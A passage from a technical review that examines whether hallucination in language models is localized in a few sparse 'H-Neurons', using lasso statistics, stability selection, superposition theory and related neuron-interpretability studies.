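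These experiments are strong evidence that the neurons influence the behavior, but weaker evidence that they are necessary for it. Scaling a neuron could change the answer even if other neurons can substitute for it, and the 23 neurons are a readable selection from a circuit more than ten times as large. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

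It is also unclear how far the results carry over to a behavior like hallucination. A question about Dallas always has the same two steps, which the researcher knows, but made-up answers can concern anything. The neurons behind a false birth date may differ from those behind a false drug interaction. If each kind of error had its own circuit of 200 neurons, hallucination as a whole could involve a large part of the model even though each case was sparse.

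*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* looks at broader abilities. It ranks the neurons of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by their importance for tasks in several domains. Ablating the top 0.1% for a domain lowered accuracy in that domain more than ablating the top 0.1% for other domains did. This held for zero ablation, mean ablation and patching. It is a stricter test than a comparison with random neurons, because the top neurons for other domains are also important to the model. The result is evidence that the top neurons influence performance with some specificity to their domain, but 0.1% of the neurons in a model this size is well over a thousand.

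### Neurons for reward, sycophancy and safety

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for the model's own estimate of whether it will solve a problem. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, not neurons in the sense used so far. The findings are somewhat surprising because, by the argument above, such coordinates have no special status.

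They begin with a theoretical argument for sparsity. Let s be the hidden state and let R be 1 if the final answer will be correct and 0 if not. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a correct answer are

log [P(R=1 | s) / P(R=0 | s)] = log [p(s | R=1) / p(s | R=0)] + log [P(R=1) / P(R=0)]

The last term is the same for every s, so the first term on the right, a single number, contains everything in the hidden state that matters for the prediction. Xu and colleagues conclude that a few coordinates could in principle hold nearly all the relevant information.

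The conclusion is correct but weak, because the single number may depend on every coordinate of s. If it were the average of several thousand noisy coordinates, no small group of them would determine it. The argument also applies to any yes-or-no property of any system, however the system stores it, so it cannot distinguish a sparse code from a distributed one. Xu and colleagues offer it only as motivation. They add that, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network tends to give each of its most frequent and important features its own representation. But that representation could be a direction across many coordinates.

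Their experiments provide better evidence. They trained a small neural network to predict, before the model starts its answer, whether the answer will be right. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that AUROC hardly fell, even with less than 1% of the coordinates left. This directly compares a small set with the full one, which is necessary to support a claim of compactness. AUROC was only moderate at this early point, but it mostly stayed above 0.8 at the end of the response.

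Next, they set the top 1% of these coordinates to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Zeroing random coordinates left accuracy at 74.6%. The drop may be too large for the interpretation. A model that lost its estimate of its own chances might stop checking its work or give up too early, but there is no obvious reason for it to get almost everything wrong.

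Xu and colleagues also mention that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large values in the residual stream, in which case zeroing them might disrupt all the later layers. As evidence against this, they report that zeroing the coordinates in layer 2 halved accuracy on the mathematics problems but changed it by less than four percentage points on two tests of factual recall. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a mathematics solution is much longer than a factual answer. If the damage gave each token a 0.5% chance of derailing the response, a 5-token answer would fail about 2% of the time and a 200-token solution about 63% of the time. The study supports the claims that the coordinates predict success, are few in number, and influence reasoning. It leaves open whether they influence reasoning because they hold an estimate of success, and Xu and colleagues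 describe the interventions as preliminary.

In a 2025 study of sycophancy, researchers tuned only about 3% of a model's feed-forward neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that would be about 10,400 neurons, roughly 300 times the number of H-Neurons. Tuning is also a poor test of where a behavior comes from, because training can give neurons a new role. Successful tuning shows at most that the chosen neurons can influence the behavior.

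Chen and colleagues wrote about "safety neurons" in 2024, and later work on the idea allows for redundancy. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. It finds a set of neurons that affect whether the model refuses a request, and fixes them at an average value. It then trains new probes on the altered model and searches again among the remaining neurons, for up to three rounds, to catch backup neurons that stay inactive while the first set is working. A researcher who stopped after one round could show that the first set affects refusal, but not that it is the only set that can.

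### Whether most neurons have one job

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a more general case for studying neurons in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers gave up on neurons for bad reasons. The usual view has been that superposition makes it impossible to understand a network without first untangling it. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for this view but now thinks he and others misread it.

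Much of his argument concerns InceptionV1, an older image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated things, since the small versions should then have been the hardest to interpret.

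Neurons that still seem to do several unrelated things often started with one and expanded from it. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what one counts as a single thing. In a demonstration from the essay, which Yavuz describes, removing 18 neurons changes a model's answer about *The Lion King*.

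If Cammarata is right, one objection to the mechanism reading becomes weaker, because a neuron that a probe selects is more likely to have a role that someone can identify. But even if each neuron has only one role, a single behavior might still depend on many neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published after the essay, illustrates the difference. The researchers studied a Qwen model in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. On each pass they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

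inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. The number, however, rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The second figure is about 1,200 times the number of H-Neurons in the same model. The two are not in conflict, since predicting ordinary text draws on nearly everything a model can do and a single behavior may need far less. But sparsity of the kind that Tigges and colleagues measured is compatible with very large numbers of neurons working at once, and gives little reason to expect that any particular behavior will depend on a few dozen.

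Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, so the two uses are related. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the facts were distributed over neurons that could each be interpreted individually.

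Neurons can still be useful for controlling a model's behavior. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a probe. The vectors these neurons write steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This is evidence that the neurons influence behavior and are moderately predictive. It also avoids one weakness of H-Neurons, because the selection used no sparsity penalty.

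It is unclear how well this applies to the behaviors that safety researchers care about. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text might do something else on such inputs.

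### Models trained to be sparse

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models so that most of their weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and the researchers can prune the model to a small circuit that still does a given task. Arora and colleagues cite the work as evidence that sparsity in the architecture helps interpretability. The results show that a transformer can do some tasks with compact circuits, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary models do so, because the training method imposed the sparsity.

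Critics objected in February 2026 that the pruned circuits may be unfaithful, meaning they may not work the way the full model does. Suppose a model normally uses the noun to choose between "is" and "are", but could also use the word before the noun, "this" or "these". Pruning searches for any small part that gives the right answers while the rest is fixed, so it might keep only the route through "this" and "these". The pruned circuit would then score well on faithfulness as Arora and colleagues define it, since their formula compares only outputs, even though the full model hardly uses this route. Their completeness score would reveal the problem, because removing the circuit from the full model would leave the noun route working and the answers mostly right.

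## The case that the regularization chose the neurons

The L1 penalty in a sparse probe makes only the probe sparse, whereas training a weight-sparse transformer changes the model itself. A short list of neurons from a sparse probe may therefore reflect the penalty and tell us little about the model. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1990s, mainly for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues used a version of the lasso for yes-or-no labels, and most of what statisticians know about the lasso applies to it.

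### Why weights become exactly zero

As in the H-Neuron probes, training minimizes a loss plus the L1 penalty:

loss(θ) + λ Σ |θ_j|

Take a neuron j whose weight is zero, and hold the other weights fixed. Moving θ_j away from zero by a small amount ε, in whichever direction helps, lowers the loss by about g_j · ε, where

g_j = |Σ x_ij (y_i − p_i)|

Here x_ij is the neuron's score on example i, y_i is the label, p_i is the probe's current prediction and the sum runs over all examples. So g_j measures how well the neuron tracks the errors the rest of the probe still makes. The same move adds λε to the penalty. If g_j is smaller than λ, the move raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so the best weight is exactly zero.

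An L2 penalty, λ Σ θ_j², adds only λε² for a weight of size ε. Suppose g_j is 3 and λ is 5. A weight of 0.01 then lowers the loss by about 0.03. L1 adds a penalty of 0.05, so the weight stays at zero, but L2 adds only 0.0005. An L2 probe therefore gives some weight to nearly every neuron.

In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Robert Tibshirani (1996) explains the same fact geometrically. With two weights, a limit on the sum of their absolute values confines them to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. The best fit inside the diamond often falls on a corner, where one weight is zero. A limit on the sum of squares confines them to a circle, which has no corners.

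A neuron can carry real information and still get a weight of zero if what it adds to the other neurons is worth less than the penalty λ. Tibshirani's simulations show that the number of selected variables can reveal little. Each dataset had 20 observations of eight variables, and he set the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data left out of the fit.

| Variables that really mattered | Average number the lasso kept | Lasso error | Ridge error |
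|---|---|---|---|
| All 8, equally | 5.0 | 5.30 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2.43 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.89 | 3.53 |

The lasso kept about five variables whether one of the eight mattered or all of them did. The errors were more informative than the number of variables kept, though they are comparable only within a row. Ridge regression had much lower error than the lasso when every variable had a modest effect, and much higher error when a single variable had a large one.

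### Two neurons with the same signal

Suppose that two neurons have identical scores on every example and that the probe needs a total weight of 0.4 on them. Any split gives the same predictions. The L1 penalty is also the same for any split, since 0.4 + 0 equals 0.2 + 0.2. The L2 penalty is lowest for an equal split, where it is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, compared with 0.4² = 0.16 when one neuron gets all the weight, so an L2 probe divides the weight equally. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) prove that every strictly convex penalty, including L2, gives identical variables equal weights, while L1 leaves the split undetermined.

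Real neurons are never exact copies, but near-copies are enough to cause trouble. Take two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, whose correlations with the label in the training sample are 0.50 and 0.49. With both neurons on a common scale and a squared-error loss, the best weights are:

| Penalty | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Both together | 0.14 | 0.13 |

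If another sample reversed the two correlations, the L1 probe would put all the weight on neuron 2. Zou and Hastie observe that the lasso tends to keep one variable, chosen arbitrarily, from a highly correlated group.

The choice is more arbitrary with less data. With 200 examples, chance produces gaps of about 0.01 between the two correlations, so a new sample could easily favor the other neuron. With 4,000 examples, chance gaps shrink to about 0.002. If neuron 1's true correlation is 0.01 higher, the probe will then select it almost every time, even though neuron 2 would predict nearly as well.

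Ryan Tibshirani's *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that if the scores come from a continuous distribution, the lasso has exactly one best set of weights for a given dataset, with probability one. Ties arise mainly with discrete data. In one of the paper's examples, two algorithms solved the same problem equally well, but one kept three variables and the other kept four. Neuron activations are close to continuous, so a researcher who refits a probe on the same data should get the same neurons. That reproducibility is no evidence that the behavior is uniquely localized in those neurons, because chance variation in that sample may have determined which of two neurons was kept.

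### When the lasso finds the right set

In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) assume that a linear model with only a few nonzero weights generated the labels. They derive the irrepresentable condition, under which the lasso recovers exactly the variables with nonzero weights as the data grow. To check it for an irrelevant neuron, one predicts that neuron's score from the relevant neurons by ordinary regression and adds up the coefficients, reversing the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant neuron.

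For example, suppose the label depends equally on two uncorrelated neurons, A and B. A third neuron, C, equals 0.6A + 0.6B plus some noise and has no effect of its own. The coefficients add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. The penalty favors C because one unit of weight on C brings in 0.6 units of A and 0.6 units of B, which would take 1.2 units of weight on A and B directly. Zhao and Yu prove that in such cases no amount of data and no choice of λ will reliably produce the set {A, B}.

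A near-copy of a single neuron still narrowly meets the condition. If C had a correlation of 0.99 with A and none with B, the total would be 0.99, and with unlimited data the lasso would find the right set. But the closer the total is to 1, the more data the lasso needs.

With 348,160 neurons, the condition has to hold for every one outside the true set, and nobody can check it without knowing that set. It probably fails for many behaviors, because each layer's input includes the combined output of all the earlier ones, so many neurons are likely to be mixtures like C. The lasso also often selects extra variables in practice. In a simulation by Robert Tibshirani with three relevant variables and the penalty set by a variant of cross-validation, the lasso selected all three 95.5% of the time, but it selected those three and no others only 2.5% of the time.

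Even if the method perfectly recovered the neurons with nonzero weights in the best linear predictor of the label, this would not show that those neurons produce the behavior, because a neuron can help predict the label without affecting the behavior.

### The ceiling on the size of the set

An L1 probe can't keep more neurons than it has training examples. Suppose a probe has 4,000 examples and nonzero weights on 4,001 neurons. Each neuron's scores form a list of 4,000 numbers, and 4,001 such lists can't all be linearly independent. We can therefore raise some weights and lower others without changing any prediction.

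While no weight changes sign, the penalty changes at a constant rate along such a shift, so there is always a direction in which it doesn't increase. Shifting the weights in that direction until one reaches zero gives a probe with 4,000 neurons that makes the same predictions and is at least as good by the training objective. For continuous data the best probe is unique, so it must be one of these smaller ones. Ryan Tibshirani's proof covers the logistic loss as well as squared error.

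The H-Neuron probes had 4,000 training examples, so they could select at most about 1.1% of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and about 0.2% of the 2,293,760 in Llama-3.3-70B. This limit would be the same for any behavior, including one that involved every neuron in the model.

This makes the published percentages less impressive than they look. Gao and colleagues emphasize that H-Neurons are less than 0.1% of all neurons, but in the 70B model the method alone guarantees a share below 0.18%. This cap falls as models grow, because the number of examples stays the same, so it would be unsurprising if the share of H-Neurons also fell somewhat.

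The absolute counts are harder to dismiss. The probe for Gemma 3 4B kept about 35 neurons with positive weights, though the ceiling would have allowed 4,000, and the largest of the six sets has about 240. The number of examples did not produce these counts, but they do depend on the strength of the penalty.

### How the penalty strength was chosen

Gao and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They reason that too strong a penalty would exclude some of the neurons behind hallucination, while too weak a penalty would include neurons that the model needs for general language use.

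The second score tends to favor small sets, because suppressing more neurons usually does more damage. Suppose a weak penalty selects 300 neurons, with a probe accuracy of 79% and a trivia score of 60% after suppression, and a stronger penalty selects 30, with 77% and 63%. The totals are 139 and 140, so the smaller set scores higher even though it predicts worse. The second score also favors neurons that make little difference to the model's answers, and a set with no effect at all would do well on it. Gao and colleagues write that their criterion ensures that redundant neurons are excluded. It may exclude neurons whose loss would harm the model, but it doesn't test whether a selected neuron has a substitute.

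They state that they used an L1 penalty because they hypothesized that a sparse subset of neurons drives hallucination. That is a legitimate reason to choose the method, but the sparsity of the result then can't count as evidence for the hypothesis, because the method would have returned a small set even if the hypothesis were false.

The number of H-Neurons depends partly on how many questions the researchers collected, because the loss is a sum over examples and the penalty is not. Duplicating every example at the same λ has the same effect as halving λ, which generally lets more neurons pass the threshold.

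The lasso penalty also depends on the scale of each variable, so statisticians normally rescale variables to have the same spread before fitting. Gao and colleagues mention no such step in their account of the probe. Suppose two neurons are equally informative, but hallucination shifts one's CETT score by 0.10 and the other's by 0.01. The second needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so it incurs ten times the penalty. Without rescaling, the probe would favor neurons whose contributions to their layer vary a lot. Changing such neurons might well affect the model's output more than changing randomly chosen ones, whatever the behavior under study.

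### Weight without signal

A neuron can even earn a large weight without carrying any information about the behavior. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. The simplest case has two measurements:

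x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

x₁ and x₂ contain the same noise, so x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. The best linear classifier gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

Suppose the signal is +1 for hallucinations and −1 for correct answers, both equally common, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Then x₁ alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, x₂ alone gives 0.5, which is chance, and the two together give 1. Ranked by the absolute size of their weights, the two measurements would tie for first place.

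A strong L1 penalty offers some protection against selecting x₂. As λ decreases in this example, x₁ enters the model first, because x₂ is uncorrelated with the label. With a squared-error loss, x₂ enters only when λ has fallen to 44% of the level at which x₁ entered. By then x₁ has brought noise into the prediction, and subtracting x₂ removes enough of it to lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

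Suppressors are a plausible problem for CETT scores because all the neurons in a layer share a denominator, the length of the layer's output. If that length rises for an unrelated reason, the scores of the other neurons tend to fall together. A probe can correct for this by giving negative weight to a neuron that reflects only the shared change. Such a neuron would not count as an H-Neuron, but the probe's accuracy would depend on it. In the example, the positively weighted measurement has an AUROC of 0.76 without its partner. If the noise instead moves the two scores in opposite directions, as with x₁ = signal − noise, the suppressor gets a positive weight and would count as an H-Neuron even though it has no information about hallucination.

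Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly each measurement varies with the classifier's output. In the example, the output x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the suppressor x₂ gets a value of 0 in the pattern. Researchers could compute the same pattern for all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B. It would reveal any suppressors among the H-Neurons and show how many other neurons follow the probe's output as closely as the H-Neurons do.

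### Control tasks

Researchers who probed earlier language models had a related worry, that a probe might succeed because of its own flexibility. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same in the training and test data, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe could do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label, so they judged probes by how much better they did on the real task than on the control. Cavus and colleagues note that probes can reach high accuracy on such random tasks, which makes a high score on the real task harder to interpret.

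A linear probe on 35 neurons can memorize little through its weights, but choosing those 35 from 348,160 gives it another way to fit the data. There are about 2^511 possible sets, so the choice alone could in principle fit arbitrary labels on up to about 500 examples.

A control for claims about sparsity would apply the same procedure to properties that nobody expects to have a dedicated mechanism, such as whether a question has an even number of words or whether its answer begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If a few dozen neurons predicted these nearly as well as they predict hallucination, small predictive sets would be easy to find, so finding one would mean little. The hallucination result would be more remarkable if the probes for these properties failed on new questions.

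### What a penalty cannot do

The L1 penalty can explain why the probe is sparse, but not why it is accurate on new questions. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe using only the H-Neurons correctly classified 76.9% of new TriviaQA responses and 71.0% of BioASQ responses. Both figures would be close to 50% if the H-Neurons carried no information about hallucination.

It also rules out one kind of distributed code. If 10,000 independent neurons each had a correlation of 0.01 with the label, together they would determine it completely, because the squared correlations of independent variables add up and 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. But a sparse probe could not find them. Among p unrelated neurons measured on n examples, the largest chance correlation is roughly √(2 ln p / n), which is 0.08 for 348,160 neurons and 4,000 examples. Thousands of useless neurons would therefore correlate better with the label in the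 training data than a typical useful one, and the probe would do badly on new questions. Since the H-Neurons do well on new questions, at least some neurons must carry a fairly strong signal.

The effect of switching to an L2 penalty also suggests that hallucination is not just the sum of many faint signals. Ridge regression, which uses this penalty, did far better than the lasso in the simulation where all eight variables mattered equally, but Gao and colleagues gained only 1 to 3% in accuracy from the switch. Even this small gain may not come from faint signals, because Zou and Hastie note that ridge regression also tends to predict better than the lasso when variables are highly correlated.

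But a set of neurons can predict held-out data well even if some of them are unrelated to the behavior. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrate this problem with the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples, so only those six could have a real connection with vitamin production. When they set the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, which aims for the best predictions on held-out data, the selected set included 14 of the shuffled genes.

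Nor does held-out accuracy say anything about the neurons left out, which could include many near-copies of each H-Neuron.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose a way to find which selections depend on the particular sample. Their method fits the lasso to a random half of the data, records the selected variables, and repeats this about 100 times, drawing a new half each time. A variable is stable if the lasso selects it in more than a fraction π of the fits, where π is typically between 0.6 and 0.9. When there are more variables than examples, the procedure takes about 25 times as much computation as a single fit on all the data.

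The method comes with a limit on errors. If each fit selects q of the p variables on average, the expected number of stable variables that are really irrelevant is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 35 neurons per fit, 348,160 neurons in total and π = 0.9, the limit is about 0.004. So if a few of the H-Neurons passed this test, chance would be a very poor explanation. The proof assumes that the irrelevant variables are statistically interchangeable. That is unlikely to be true of neurons from different layers, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the limit held up well on real data.

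They also describe a randomized version of the lasso, which multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in every fit. This helps with neurons like C in the earlier example. When C's penalty doubles while those of A and B stay the same, C provides only 0.6 units of signal per unit of penalty, compared with 1 for A or B. C then loses its advantage, so over many fits the lasso selects it less often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomized version can find the right variables even where the irrepresentable condition fails. In the test with shuffled genes, it ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled one, whereas only three had stood out with the ordinary lasso.

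Near-copies remain a problem, and the proof does not cover them. If ten neurons carry the same signal and each fit selects one of them at random, each has a selection frequency of 10%, and none counts as stable. A researcher might wrongly conclude that there was no reliable signal. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also recording how often a fit selects at least one member of a group. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) develops the method for groups of correlated variables. It also describes a refinement by Shah and Samworth that fits the lasso to both halves of each random split and gives stronger guarantees when the penalty strength is fixed.

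For H-Neurons, if individual neurons appeared in 90% of the fits, they would be better predictors than their neighbors, though perhaps only slightly. If each appeared in 20% but some member of its correlated group appeared in nearly all of them, the group would carry the signal and the penalty would have determined which member was selected. If neither the neurons nor their groups appeared often, the data wouldn't support naming any neurons.

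### The elastic net and accuracy curves

Zou and Hastie introduced the elastic net, which combines an L1 and an L2 penalty. The L1 penalty still removes weak variables, while the L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated ones, so they tend to enter or leave the model together. In the example with two near-copies, the elastic net kept both. Zou and Hastie prove that when two variables' weights have the same sign, the gap between the weights is at most proportional to √(2(1 − r)), where r is the variables' correlation. This factor is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 but 0.77 at a correlation of 0.7, so the guarantee is strong only for near-copies. The elastic net also removes the ceiling on the number of neurons selected and can in principle keep them all.

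Refitting the H-Neuron probe with an elastic net would show how many correlated neurons the L1 penalty had left out. If the set grew from 35 neurons to several thousand while accuracy stayed the same, the original 35 would look like representatives of larger groups. If it grew to only 40, the original neurons would have few close correlates, and the claim that the regularization chose them would lose much of its support. However, a larger set would not show that the mechanism is larger, because the elastic net also keeps neurons whose activity merely follows that of others.

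The diagnostic protocol of Cavus and colleagues includes a comparison that takes less computation, between the neurons L1 selects and those with the largest weights in a pure L2 probe. Where L1 would give all the weight to one of 50 near-copies, L2 gives each about a fiftieth of it, so each may rank below a lone neuron with a much weaker signal. If L1 had picked representatives from large groups, we would therefore expect little overlap between the two lists.

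Researchers can also vary the penalty and plot held-out accuracy against the number of neurons kept. A strong L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, which could lower accuracy at small sizes, so they should refit an ordinary classifier on the selected neurons at each size. If every neuron carried an equal and independent share of the information, accuracy would keep rising well beyond ten neurons. For example, if ten neurons gave an AUROC of 0.65, 100 would give about 0.89. If accuracy leveled off at ten neurons, the behavior would not be spread out in that way. But accuracy would level off just as early if the model contained a thousand interchangeable copies of the same ten neurons.

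## The case that the behavior is distributed and only read out sparsely

On the distributed reading, the model uses many neurons for the behavior, and a small sample of them is enough for a probe to predict it. Even random neurons in Mistral-7B predicted hallucination better than guessing, so a probe trained with an L1 penalty may be selecting from many informative neurons. Superposition theory explains why a network might spread its features over shared neurons. A simple statistical model shows how a few dozen neurons could then predict the behavior almost as well as several hundred thousand.

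### Features as overlapping directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They use "feature" to mean roughly a property of the input, such as being in French. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A later layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

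A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If two features' directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one feature changes the reading for the other, which is called interference. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is present at strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 (cos 72°) for its two neighbors, and −0.81 for the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative numbers with zero, only the reading for the feature that is present stays above zero.

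This stops working when two features that are not neighbors are present together. Each then has a readout of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a readout of 0.62, so the network detects the wrong one. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is independently present on a fraction p of inputs, the benefit of representing it grows in proportion to p, but the chance that a given pair is present grows with p², as Gurnee and colleagues point out. A given pair occurs together on 25% of inputs when p is 50%, but on only one input in 10,000 when p is 1%. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with little interference.

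A small network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always present, stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons follow from the same geometry. If a layer has more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so on average a neuron must respond to more than one. Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten features and five neurons, and when the features were very rare, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features. A probe limited to one neuron couldn't distinguish its target feature from three others, but adding the second neuron in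 the pair would make that possible.

A feature in superposition may therefore involve only a few neurons rather than a whole layer, but a linear probe can make it look more spread out because the probe has no threshold to remove interference. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues describe two rare features stored in one dimension. A readout with a threshold can recover both almost perfectly, but every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The probe may need extra neurons to cancel interference that the model's next layer removes with its nonlinearity.

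### Why important features may get their own neurons

The same theory predicts that some features will have dedicated neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each of which counted 20% less in the training loss than the one before. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled features of low importance, while most of the others remained dedicated. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the dedicated neurons tended to serve the most important features.

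*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. The suggestion about safety-critical features needs qualifying, because in the toy models a feature is important if representing it lowers the training loss. A property can matter a great deal to safety researchers but hardly affect next-token prediction.

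For hallucination, the theory could support either side. A general signal that the model has no stored answer would be useful on many inputs, so it might well have its own neurons. A signal specific to invented drug interactions would be rare and more likely to share neurons with other features. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence that a model has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that they can arise incidentally from regularization or noise during training.

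It is also unclear how closely the toy models resemble real ones, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, and Cammarata now doubts that superposition explains much about trained networks. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested two of the theory's assumptions, that activations are sums of feature directions and that only a few features are active at once. They fitted such sums to activations from several small language models. Fitting these activations took fewer active features than fitting control data, and in four versions of BERT the first and last layers took the fewest. This supports the assumptions but does not show whether the feature directions line up with neurons.

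### One hundred features in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models, and much of current sparse probing practice goes back to their study. They used seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, all trained on the same data, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation.

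They trained a separate probe on each layer and compared several ways of choosing its k neurons. The simplest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation when the feature is present and when it is absent. Another ranks them by their weights in an L1-penalized probe. A third searches for the best possible set for up to one minute. For larger k, they used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, discards those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats.

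They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of the probe's detections that are correct and the share of real cases that it detects. A perfect probe scores 1. These are the averages over models and features, using the best layer in each case:

| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
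| Difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| L1-penalized probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Search for the best set | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

One well-chosen neuron predicted better than eight random ones, so the information was far from evenly spread. But the eight random neurons still did fairly well, and Gurnee and colleagues remark that even random neurons contain substantial information about these features. The comparison may overstate how much information random neurons contain, because before every experiment the researchers kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference in averages. If the random sets came from this filtered group, they were drawn from the better neurons. The effect would be largest in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where each layer has 16,384 neurons.

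The averages also hide large differences between features, which came out most clearly in case studies of compound words and of whole languages.

### Compound words in early layers

"Social security" means something that neither word means alone, but the model receives it as two tokens. For 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that are active on the second word of the phrase but inactive when either word is paired with a different word. In early layers, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. Looking only at this result, a researcher could prematurely conclude that the model has a dedicated "social security" neuron.

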